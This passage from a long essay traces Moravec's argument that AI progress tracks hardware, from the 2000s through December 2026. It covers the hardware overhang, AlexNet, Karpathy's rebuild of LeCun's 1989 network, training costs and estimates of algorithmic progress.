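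He also had an economic reason. In 2003 he wrote that a mobile robot's computer could at best replace a human driver worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. This explains why nobody would deploy a robot run by a supercomputer, but research doesn't have to be cheaper than a driver. At $500 an hour, a thousand hours would have cost $500,000, which a large project could have paid if its leaders had expected to learn enough.

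The trial argument gives a better reason, which is that finding a program may take far more computing than running it. A hypothetical search of a thousand trials, each a year long, would have taken Blue Gene/L more than 350 years, even if the machine had done no other work.

Poor access to hardware was already becoming a weaker excuse by the end of the decade. In 2009 J. Storrs Hall, who had written the book *Beyond AI*, said in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP* that graphics cards costing around $500 could do a couple of trillion operations a second. Fifty of them would nominally reach Moravec's 10^14 for about $25,000, excluding the computers to hold them. The cards were awkward to program, and few programs could use their full speed, but a well-equipped laboratory could now afford the hardware.

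### What would have counted against the argument

If lack of access to hardware could explain every failure, the hardware optimists would never have to admit being wrong. The necessity claim is the easiest to refute, because it would take only one human-level program running on a computer far below parity. Refuting the short-lag claim would take longer, since machines at parity would have to become cheap and many people would have to spend years trying to program them without producing human-level AI.

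Estimates of how long software would take to follow adequate hardware varied. Kurzweil allowed about ten years. The version of the argument that Shulman and Sandberg summarised allowed two decades, which would probably put human-level AI before 2060. In a blog version of the same argument, Sandberg allowed thirty years and arrived at 2070. On any of these estimates, the claim was still untested in 2011. It could be tested only if its supporters kept to one estimate of the brain's computing power, because raising that estimate each time programs disappointed could protect the argument forever. Moravec's estimate had already gone up tenfold.

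In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec proposed a way to test his assumption. If it was wrong, he wrote, people would eventually find particular animal or human skills that robots could not match even with enough computing power for the whole brain. His scale gives the power needed for simpler animals, so the test could start with them before human-level hardware existed.

By that standard, Moravec's predictions did badly over the decade. Hall estimated that a top-end personal computer in 2007 could do around 10^11 operations a second, or 100,000 MIPS. That was twenty times what Moravec had specified for a lizard in 1999 and as much as he had specified for a mouse. Yet in 2010, shops sold robots that vacuumed floors but none that could be programmed for almost any simple chore, even though the hardware was cheap and available to roboticists.

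This doesn't cleanly refute the argument, because a useful household robot also needs good hands, sensors and batteries at a price people will pay, and Moravec complained that only a few dozen small groups were working on the problem. But he had expected sales of simple robots to fund better ones, so the small market was also a failure of his forecast. The result still suggests that software could lag hardware by many years, even for lizard-level intelligence.

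### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in an *MIT Technology Review* essay, "The Singularity Isn't Near", that the lag could be much longer. The essay disputed Kurzweil's prediction that machines would far surpass human intelligence and transform civilisation by 2045. Allen had funded a large brain research institute, so he knew how slowly that work goes.

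AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require scientific progress to speed up enormously. Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow instead, because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that researchers find more variation among neurons the closer they look, so understanding the brain gets harder as people learn more.

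Kurzweil answered in the same magazine a week later. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen and Greaves had borrowed the title of his 2005 book but cited only an essay from 2001. He also denied that software was standing still, and took his main example from a December 2010 report by President Obama's science advisers. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had looked at a standard production-planning problem, which would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute. That is 43 million times faster:

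- Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000.
- Better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

Over fifteen years, the hardware in this example doubled in speed about every eighteen months, and the algorithms about every twelve months. This is much better evidence than Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of programmers' productivity, and a good answer to Lanier.

It is a weaker answer to Allen and Greaves, because making a known method 43,000 times faster is a different kind of progress from finding the first method that works. In 1988 people already had a method that would solve the planning problem in 82 years. They knew exactly what counted as a solution and could measure every improvement. Nobody had a program that could understand a story or look after a child, however fast it ran.

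The complexity brake's weak point is its assumption that engineers must understand the brain first. Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. That is true in principle, but a person who doesn't know which details matter has to copy nearly all of them, and the Blue Brain figures show how much computing power that takes. Moravec could have given a better reply. If people can find programs by trial and error, they don't need a theory of the brain, and the variation among its neurons is a problem only for neuroscientists. Kurzweil could use this reply only in part, because his timetable depended on copying the brain's methods.

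### Hardware that waits for software

If Allen and Greaves were right and the software came very late, computers would keep improving in the meantime. Shulman and Sandberg worked out the consequences in a talk in Munich in October 2010. They used the term "hardware overhang" for the computing power, beyond what a new AI needs, that already exists when somebody writes the program.

In an example with invented numbers, a program needs 10^14 operations a second to match the speed of human thought, and a laboratory's budget buys twice as much computing every eighteen months. If the laboratory finds the program in the first year it can afford 10^14 operations a second, it can run one copy at first and two copies eighteen months later. If it finds the program twenty years later instead, it can run about 10,000 copies on the first day, or fewer, faster ones.

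Those copies could then work on improving AI. *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg's account of the talk, concludes that after an early arrival, change would at first grow only about as fast as hardware does, while a late arrival could be sudden. Pessimists about software should therefore expect a late but very sharp transition. Sandberg found it hard to see how anybody could coherently argue for a transition that was both late and smooth.

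He thought the late version was more dangerous because most societies would be unprepared after decades of disappointment, and whoever had the program first would have a large advantage and a reason to skimp on safety. One remedy was to slow Moore's law deliberately, but he doubted anybody would want to.

Sandberg leaned towards seeing software as the constraint. He noted that computer hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Moravec would have disputed the billionfold figure, since that is the gap between the PDP-10 and the largest supercomputers of 2010, which AI researchers mostly did not use.

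The claim that an early arrival would be gradual also depends on the first AI needing nearly all the computing power its makers can afford just to run. If they have to train it, the overhang may exist from the start. A laboratory that trains a program on a thousand computers, each able to run one finished copy, can run a thousand copies as soon as training ends. An inefficient first version would have the opposite effect, since even a program that arrived late might need all the available hardware until somebody improved it.

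Extra copies would not necessarily speed up progress either. Ten thousand artificial researchers would still have to wait for one another's results, as Sandberg thought human researchers did. They could shorten the waits by thinking faster, but a late arrival of human-level AI would be as abrupt as he feared only if machines quickly overcame the obstacles that had held people up for decades.

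## 2012 to 2026: Neural networks succeed once computing power is plentiful

Bostrom wrote in the 1990s that backpropagation became impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. By 2000 most AI researchers had turned to other methods. After graphics cards became cheap and easy to program, a few groups tried backpropagation again on bigger networks, and within about a decade neural networks had become the main method in most of AI. Apart from chess, this is the best example for the hardware optimists, because people had the main idea more than twenty years before they had computers fast enough to use it well.

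### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

A graphics card has hundreds of small processors that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Manufacturers designed the cards for video games, but they also suit neural networks, because training one consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Until 2007 programmers had to express such calculations as graphics operations. That year the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, a system that let them write fairly ordinary code instead.

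In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues asked whether backpropagation failed on networks with many layers or only needed more training time. There was good reason to expect failure. Backpropagation calculates a correction for the last layer and passes it back through the earlier ones, but the correction tends to shrink at every step, so the early layers hardly learn. Other researchers had responded with increasingly elaborate training procedures. Cireşan's group, in Lugano, Switzerland, instead trained a plain network for longer.

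"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition" used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The best network had five hidden layers and 12 million connections. Before each pass through the data, every digit was slightly rotated, stretched and warped, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Training took 114.5 hours on one graphics card, which ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. On the processor, the run would have taken about six months.

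The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with the previous record of 39, set with a more complicated method. The result shows that the old, plain method could perform about as well as elaborate ones once it had enough computing power, though a difference of four digits is too small to show that it was better. Cireşan and his co-authors concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", although they expected the best future methods to combine the two.

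Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, used convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of connections at every position in a picture, so they don't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. They estimated that ordinary computers had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s, and that graphics cards added another factor of 50 to 100. Together, these gains amount to a speedup of 3 to 6 million times in about twenty years.

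Their 25 networks, voting together, got 0.54% of traffic signs wrong, about half the human error rate, after 37 hours of training on four graphics cards. They estimated that training one network on about a million Chinese characters would have taken more than a year without graphics cards, but with them it took a few days. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a history of the field by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a member of the group, counts their win in a 2011 traffic-sign contest as the first superhuman result in a controlled test of visual recognition.

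### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet was much harder than digits and traffic signs, which are small, tidy problems. It held more than 15 million photographs from the web, and people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk had labelled them with about 22,000 categories. The yearly ImageNet contest used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. A program could name five categories for each test picture, and the judges counted an error only if all five were wrong.

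In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up had 26.2%. Their network, later known as AlexNet, had five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones, with about 650,000 neurons and 60 million adjustable numbers, or weights. It learned like this:

1. The program took a batch of training pictures and cropped or mirrored them at random, which stretched the data further.
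2. The network estimated how likely each of the 1,000 categories was.
3. Backpropagation compared the estimates with the labels and adjusted the weights.
4. The program repeated this until it had gone through all 1.2 million pictures about 90 times.

Training one network took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which had sold for $500 each. That network had an error rate of about 18%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full collection of 15 million pictures, but the single network would also have beaten the runner-up easily.

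AlexNet takes about 1.43 billion operations to process a picture and about three times as many to learn from it, so training it with 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures takes roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. Moravec's 100-MIPS personal computer of 1997 would have needed about 150 years to do this. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could in principle have done it in about four days, if it had kept up its full speed. Powerful enough computers therefore existed in 1997, but the people who had access to them would not have used them this way. This fits Moravec's distinction between the computers that exist and the ones AI researchers can get.

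The supercomputer would also have lacked training data, because nobody had collected a million labelled photographs in 1997. A network with 60 million weights can memorise a small set of pictures, and a faster processor doesn't prevent that. The labels are a kind of knowledge, so ImageNet partly supports Hanson's suspicion that faster machines were not enough. But this knowledge was easy to produce. The contest had about as many labels, 1.2 million, as the rules that Cyc's staff took a hundred person-years to write, and anyone can label a photograph of a dog in a few seconds without knowing how to define a dog.

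Krizhevsky's team also had new ideas. They used a simpler formula for each neuron's output, which made training several times faster. They also used dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step so that the network can't rely too much on any one. Still, they wrote that all their experiments suggested they could get better results simply by waiting for faster graphics chips and bigger datasets.

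### A 1989 network with 33 years of hindsight

Rebuilding an older program and improving it one step at a time is a direct way to find out how much it lacked besides hardware. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a small convolutional network to read digits from American envelopes. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 pixels square. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network got 5% of the test digits wrong.

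In a March 2022 blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described rebuilding it. The original images no longer existed, so he shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. His laptop finished the training in about 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast as the Sun, and the network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. He then added later methods one at a time.

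| Version of the network | Errors out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| 1989 design and method | 82 |
| Modern way of scoring the network's answers | 87 |
| Also a modern rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| Also shifting the images by up to a pixel | 43 |
| Also dropout and the simpler neuron formula | 32 |
| All of these, with seven times as many images | 24 |
| 1989 method, with seven times as many images | 54 |

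Modern methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, and more data alone removed about a third. Together they removed about 70%, although the difference between 32 errors with modern methods alone and 24 with both is small enough to be due to chance. The same program makes the same mistakes on a faster computer, and Karpathy found that extra passes through the data barely helped the original version.

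This supports McCarthy's view more than Moravec's. With methods developed later, LeCun's group could have cut their errors by more than half on the computer they already had. A training run would have taken almost twelve days instead of three, and the finished network would have read digits just as quickly.

But someone first had to find those methods, and Karpathy's experiment also shows why that was hard in 1989. He could test a change in minutes, whereas the Sun would have taken twelve days, so it could have tested only about thirty a year. Training on more data would also have required more computing. In Karpathy's run with seven times as many images, the network processed 5 million examples in total, thirty times as many as in the original training. That run would have taken the Sun three months.

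Karpathy soon ran out of easy improvements. He thought further gains would need a larger network, and that in 1989 he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer. Many later inventions help only in networks far larger than this one. Reading digits was also an unusually easy task, on which a tiny network already got 95% right. Better methods would not have made ImageNet practical on a 1989 workstation, because training AlexNet at 10 MIPS would have taken about 1,500 years.

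### From labelled pictures to ordinary text

ImageNet still depended on people to supply the right answers, which Bostrom had seen as a limit on backpropagation. Language models get around it because ordinary text contains its own answers:

1. The program reads a passage up to some point and estimates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is.
2. The piece that actually comes next is the correct answer.
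3. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely next time.
4. The program repeats this over a very large collection of text.

To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and some reasoning. The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, made this practical on a large scale. It processes all the words of a passage at once during training, which suits graphics chips.

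GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion pieces of text. At four bytes per piece, the text came to a little over a terabyte. Cyc's typists would have needed roughly a million person-years to type that much, whereas GPT-3's training took weeks. Faster hardware therefore helped with acquiring knowledge, as Moravec's argument required, but only after people had found a suitable learning method and the web had accumulated a large amount of text.

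The training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, nearly 700,000 times as many as AlexNet's eight years earlier. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of that increase. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that computing per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning, which gives a factor of about 14 over eight years. Moving to lower-precision arithmetic on special circuits gave another factor of ten. The remaining factor of about 5,000 came mainly from spending more money to run far more chips for longer.

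### When $1,000 bought 100 million MIPS

Moravec's test was whether a machine costing about $1,000 could perform 10^14 operations a second. The date when machines meet that test depends on which kind of operation is counted. Computers can store a number in 32 bits or, less precisely, in 16. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well, so chip makers added circuits that multiply tables of 16-bit numbers very quickly.

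The first $1,000 product to reach the mark was probably Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Smith (2018), in *NVIDIA Announces the GeForce RTX 20 Series*, gives its launch date as 20 September 2018 and its starting price as $999. The table's speeds for that card come from Nvidia's technical description. For the newer cards, the speeds come from CG Channel's *NVIDIA unveils GeForce RTX 5090, 5080, 5070 Ti and 5070 GPUs* and the prices from Gulf News' *NVIDIA Blackwell GeForce RTX 50 Series opens new world*.

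| Kind of arithmetic | Card | On sale | Price | Trillion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit tables, 16-bit running totals | RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | $999 | 107.6 |
| 16-bit tables, 32-bit running totals | RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | $999 | 53.8 |
| Ordinary 32-bit | RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | $999 | 13.4 |
| Ordinary 32-bit | RTX 5080 | January 2025 | $999 | 56.3 |
| Ordinary 32-bit | RTX 5090 | January 2025 | $1,999 | 104.8 |

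With the least precise arithmetic in the table, $1,000 hardware reached parity in 2018. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it was only about halfway to parity in 2025. But Moravec meant late-1990s dollars, and American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1998 and 2025. The $1,999 card therefore cost about $1,000 in his dollars, so 32-bit parity came in January 2025. Cards then stopped getting cheaper, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports a 35% price rise in three months.

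These dates are generous because they are based on peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach, and leave out the rest of the computer. They also don't account for memory. The 2018 card has about 11,000 megabytes, one nine-thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Even so, his forecast that cheap machines would have adequate hardware in the 2020s was very good for one made in 1997.

Running GPT-3 takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), or 350 billion operations. At 10^14 operations a second, the 2018 card is fast enough to produce almost 300 tokens a second, far faster than anyone speaks. But the weights fill 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so holding them would take more than thirty of the cards. Training GPT-3 on one machine at parity would take about a hundred years.

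Later models needed far more computing to train. By outside estimates, Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations and cost roughly half a billion dollars to train. A single machine running at Moravec's rate for the brain would need about 160,000 years to perform that many operations. At the same rate, a brain performs about 6 × 10^22 operations in its first twenty years, so Grok 4's training took about 8,000 times as many.

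### The money Moravec did not expect

Moravec thought nobody would pay half a billion dollars for one program. David Villa challenged this view in April 1998, in the same set of commentaries as Hanson's questions. He gave two reasons to use a $20 million supercomputer for AI. First, it would prove that human-level AI was possible, which some serious thinkers doubted, and physicists spent far more than that to test their theories. Second, if $20 million got researchers close to human intelligence, $30 million or $40 million might take them past it, and the resulting machines could then design cheaper and better ones.

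Moravec answered that the real cost would be at least hundreds of millions, since anyone who bought such a computer would also have to keep it supplied with work. He didn't think enough people saw a need for AI or believed it would pay off. He compared AI to atomic physics before the Second World War, a field governments neglected until the atomic bomb. AI had received large sums once, in the 1960s, for automatic translation and for managing nuclear war, but computers were then so underpowered that the money could not make up for it.

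He was about right on the cost but wrong about who would pay. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 458* that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in computing facilities for AI. *Compute & Hardware*, a summary by the EA Crux Project, estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grew two- to threefold a year for eight years, and projects that a run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Eight years of such growth multiplies the cost by 250 to 6,500. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest working AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, enough to power almost 3.8 million of the 2018 graphics cards.

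Moravec did hedge, telling Hanson that Microsoft or another company might give its researchers much more computing power, though he expected this to speed up the work only somewhat. He told Villa that if household robots sold well, private investment would dwarf any government programme. Microsoft did put a billion dollars into OpenAI in 2019 and then built it a supercomputer, but household robots did not prompt the investment.

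Moravec's main argument against costly machines was that a supercomputer was too valuable to spend on imitating one person. His own prediction of factory-trained programs undermines this argument, because the cost of training a program should be compared with the earnings from all its copies, not with the value of a single human worker. If a training run costs $500 million and the developer sells the use of a million copies, each copy has to earn back only $500 of that cost.

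The factory prediction was one of his best, but his estimate that the factory's computers would be 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' was far too low. If training Grok 4 took a hundred days, the computers used ran nearly 600,000 times as fast as a machine at parity.

This also changed who could do the research. Grok 4's training alone cost as much as the thousand researchers in Moravec's model would have spent in two and a half years. Small groups can still adapt finished models and test ideas on small networks, as Karpathy did on his laptop, but only a few companies and governments can afford to find out what happens at the largest scale. Moravec had expected commercial competition to settle the balance between faster computers and more researchers, which he called "faster typewriters and more monkeys". Companies at the frontier spent most heavily on computers.

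### Moravec's view returns

As networks improved with size, more researchers adopted a view similar to Moravec's. The best-known restatement is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. He argued that general methods that use more computing power, mainly search and learning, had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject.

Albanie came to the "Compute Theory of Everything" through his own work as a computer vision researcher at Oxford. He had spent months designing specialised networks when, in early 2021, a much simpler system trained with far more computing power beat his approach. He now considers Moravec's sentence that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster hardware to be one of the most consequential in the literature, and he expects the computers due in the next few years to bring large further gains.

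Clark similarly writes that performance grows somewhat predictably with the computing and data that people put in. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI company that depends on this being true, but the record from AlexNet to 2026 supports the claim. It differs slightly from Moravec's tracking claim. Moravec expected AI to improve as a fixed sum bought more computing each year, but since 2012 spending has grown faster than the price of computing has fallen.

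In January 2026 New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* replied to Albanie that computing power is necessary but not sufficient. It argues that language models are a limited design, good at recognising patterns but in need of a partner that handles symbols step by step. AlphaZero, a successor of DeepMind's AlphaGo, made a similar combination by pairing a network with a search through possible moves. Hardware optimists can accept much of this. People had to invent convolution, dropout and the transformer, and more computing power would not have turned AlexNet into a program that writes. The two sides disagree about whether researchers readily find such ideas once they have enough computing power to test them.

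### December 2026 and the length of the lag

AI programs improved very quickly in the two years before December 2026. METR, a research group that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Albanie reports that in early 2024 the best model METR had tested succeeded half the time on tasks of about five minutes. By late 2025 that length had risen to almost five hours, though with a wide margin of error. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

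Progress in mathematics was even more striking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* how OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture, a central open problem, concerns which approximations computers can find efficiently. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, followed in November. In early December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operations on infinite-dimensional spaces.

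Moravec had expected reasoning to come last, after sight and movement, but language models learned to do mathematics from text, without a body. One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof or run a program, just as it can determine who won a game of chess or Go, so developers can let a model make enormous numbers of attempts and reward the ones that work.

AI therefore matches people at different abilities at different times. By late 2026 at the latest, it had matched them at research mathematics, but not at some other abilities, including movement and social life, which Moravec did not expect until the middle of the century. The lag between hardware parity and human-level performance is therefore at most the time from parity to December 2026 for mathematics, and at least that long for human ability as a whole.

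| Definition of hardware parity | Date reached | Years to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer, Moravec's 10^14 | March 2005 | Almost 22 |
| A laboratory's $25,000 of graphics cards, 10^14 | 2009 | About 17 |
| Fastest supercomputer, Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17 | June 2018 | 8.5 |
| $1,000, 10^14 at 16 bits | September 2018 | Just over 8 |
| $1,000 in 1998 money, 10^14 at 32 bits | January 2025 | Almost 2 |
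| $1,000 in current money, 10^14 at 32 bits | Not yet | None |

The rows for $1,000 at 16 bits and for $1,000 in 1998 money are closest to what Moravec meant. In both, the lag for mathematics was at most about eight years, well within the ten to twenty that most hardware optimists allowed. The lag for everything else has not ended, but it has not yet exceeded their estimates. Counting from the supercomputer of 2005 gives a lag of more than two decades, though Moravec would have said that was the wrong starting point.

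But the short lag did not come about as he described, because people did not find these programs on $1,000 machines. If nobody had ever spent more than $1,000 on a computer for AI, and training still took as much computing as Grok 4's did, a $1,000 machine would have to be about 160,000 times as fast as the card of 2018 to finish within a year. If computing per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, such a machine would go on sale in the mid-2050s, after a lag of about 36 years.

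## 2013 to 2026: Measuring how much computing power speeds up AI research

The successes since 2012 show that neural networks work well when people have enough computing power to train them. Moravec's argument also depends on the claim that more computing power leads researchers to find better methods sooner. This effect is hard to isolate because a company that buys more computers usually hires more researchers in the same year.

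Grace's 2013 study covered five fields besides chess. In many of the six, she found gains from better algorithms roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. That comparison treats the two as separate, so it doesn't show how often researchers needed better hardware to find better algorithms.

### How to measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually fix a level of performance and compare how much computation different methods need to reach it. If an old method takes 10^20 operations and a new one gets the same score with 10^19, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that training a network to AlexNet's level took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, which means the amount needed halved about every fifteen months.

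Few people train new language models just to match old ones, so the best-known estimate for language is statistical. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), worked roughly like this:

1. They collected hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each network's size, the amount of text it learned from, and how well it predicted new text.
2. They fitted a formula in which a model's score depends on its size, the amount of text and the year.
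3. They credited better methods with whatever improvement size and text did not explain.

By this estimate, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient over the period, or nearly three times more efficient each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists later estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold gains a year, which cover the whole process of building a model, not just the first stage of training.

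The estimates are uncertain because anything the formula misses, such as cleaner training text, counts as a better method. The largest models also got bigger almost every year, so it is hard to tell from these data whether a method helps everywhere or only on big computers.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach's group at MIT trained small transformers with and without various improvements introduced after 2017. Most of these had a compute-equivalent gain of less than 2, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer from an older design, predicted a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. With outside estimates for things the group did not test, such as better data, the total came to about 76, far below 22,000.

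Gundlach and colleagues then measured how the gains changed with scale by comparing a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly poor score at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a better score. They extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount for a notable model of 2023.

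| Change in method | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times |
| A better rule for dividing computing between network size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

These figures come from the paper's 2026 revision. The transformer and the new training rule account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms so that multiplied factors can be added. Reaching 22,000 would take a further factor of 6.5, which the group suggests could come from better data or many small improvements.

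The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and a small error in the slope of a line becomes a large one over such a long extrapolation. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as transformers, so the LSTM's disadvantage may be smaller than it seems. When Ho and colleagues let their formula include methods that help more at larger scale, however, they found that this kind of progress was negligible. But their data consist of whatever models people had published, while Gundlach's group controlled what it compared. I expect the controlled comparison to be more reliable on whether a gain depends on scale, though its estimate of 352 is not.

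If the finding is right, better ideas on old computers would have helped much less with language than with chess, where hippke found that later software could make a 1994 personal computer play like Kasparov. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods gave perhaps a 20-fold gain for a training run of only 10^16 operations, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law over the same period.

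Moravec wanted faster machines so that researchers could run more trials, but the size of each trial may matter as much. A method that cuts the computation needed by a factor of hundreds on a huge computer may look like a minor improvement, or even a loss, on a small one, so a researcher with only small computers might discard it.

Cunningham and colleagues point out another possible explanation, that researchers found methods suited to big computers because big computers were on the way and they had little reason to look for anything else. In that case, the record reflects what people searched for more than what they could have found with less computing power. Christiano raised the same difficulty about chess programmers.

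### How much computing the inventions took

Another approach is to find out how much computing power people used when they invented a method. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Where an innovation's original paper gave enough detail, he added up the operations in all its experiments.

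The experiments that produced the transformer, the most important method in modern AI, took about 4 × 10^19 operations. Its inventors at Google trained their models on one machine with eight graphics chips. Barnett rates that machine at 85 trillion operations a second, slightly below Moravec's estimate for the human brain. Running at that speed without a break, it could have done all the experiments in under six days. Moravec's 1997 personal computer would have needed more than 12,000 years.

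Barnett found that the computing used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more on experiments. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any computing, because they were faster ways of doing exactly the same arithmetic and their inventors only had to check that they ran.

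Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would still have been possible under a legal limit on computing. About half would have been possible with no more computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and about half would have been possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together nominally reach about eighty times Moravec's estimate for the brain. He concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

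The results are evidence against the idea that researchers need enormous computers to invent new methods. But Barnett counted only experiments that ended up in published papers, so if the inventors of the transformer tried twenty other designs first, his count omits those operations. He also left out most of the later work that showed which inventions still helped at large scale, which may require far more computation than the invention itself. GPT-3's training used about 7,500 times as many operations as the experiments in the transformer paper.

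The figures also have an error in the opposite direction. Researchers tend to use the computers they have, so the amount they used may be well above the amount they needed. The 2.5-fold annual growth could mean that new methods are getting harder to find, or just that laboratories have more chips.

### What OpenAI spent on experiments

Company accounts include failed experiments as well as successful ones. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on computing in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put final training at 9.6% of research and development spending on computing.

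| Use of computing | Estimated spending in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other research | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Final training of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

OpenAI therefore spent about nine dollars on experiments and other research for every dollar it spent on the training runs that produced its products. The other research included making artificial training data and training models it never released.

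The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and journalists later described, so the figures for the last quarter of 2024 are projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion. It then estimated the cost of each final training run and subtracted their total from the $5 billion. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimated took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low ends of those ranges gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. Even if all the final runs together had cost $1.5 billion, experiments and other research would have taken 70% of the $5 billion.

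Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they sold shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because they keep the chips less busy than a long training run does.

OpenAI's spending on research and development computing has kept growing, and Epoch AI's projection for 2025 is about $9 billion. A company that spends this much on experiments must believe that they help, and it knows far more about them than any outsider. The spending is stronger evidence for premise 4 of Moravec's argument than anything available in the 1990s, but it doesn't show how much slower progress would be with half the computing.

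### A formula for research output

To answer that, we need the production function that Hanson asked Moravec for in 1998. The simple form, with fixed exponents for researchers and computing power, assumes that one can always make up for a shortage of the other at the same rate. Economists often use a more flexible formula, with a constant elasticity of substitution:

*R* = [*g* × *C*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *g*) × *L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

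- *R* is the amount of effective research.
- *C* is the computing power available for experiments.
- *L* is research labour, the work of people or of AI systems that can replace them.
- *g*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on computing power.
- *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other.

When *σ* is exactly 1, the exponents involve dividing by zero, but as *σ* approaches 1 the formula converges to the simple form, *C*^*g* × *L*^(1−*g*).

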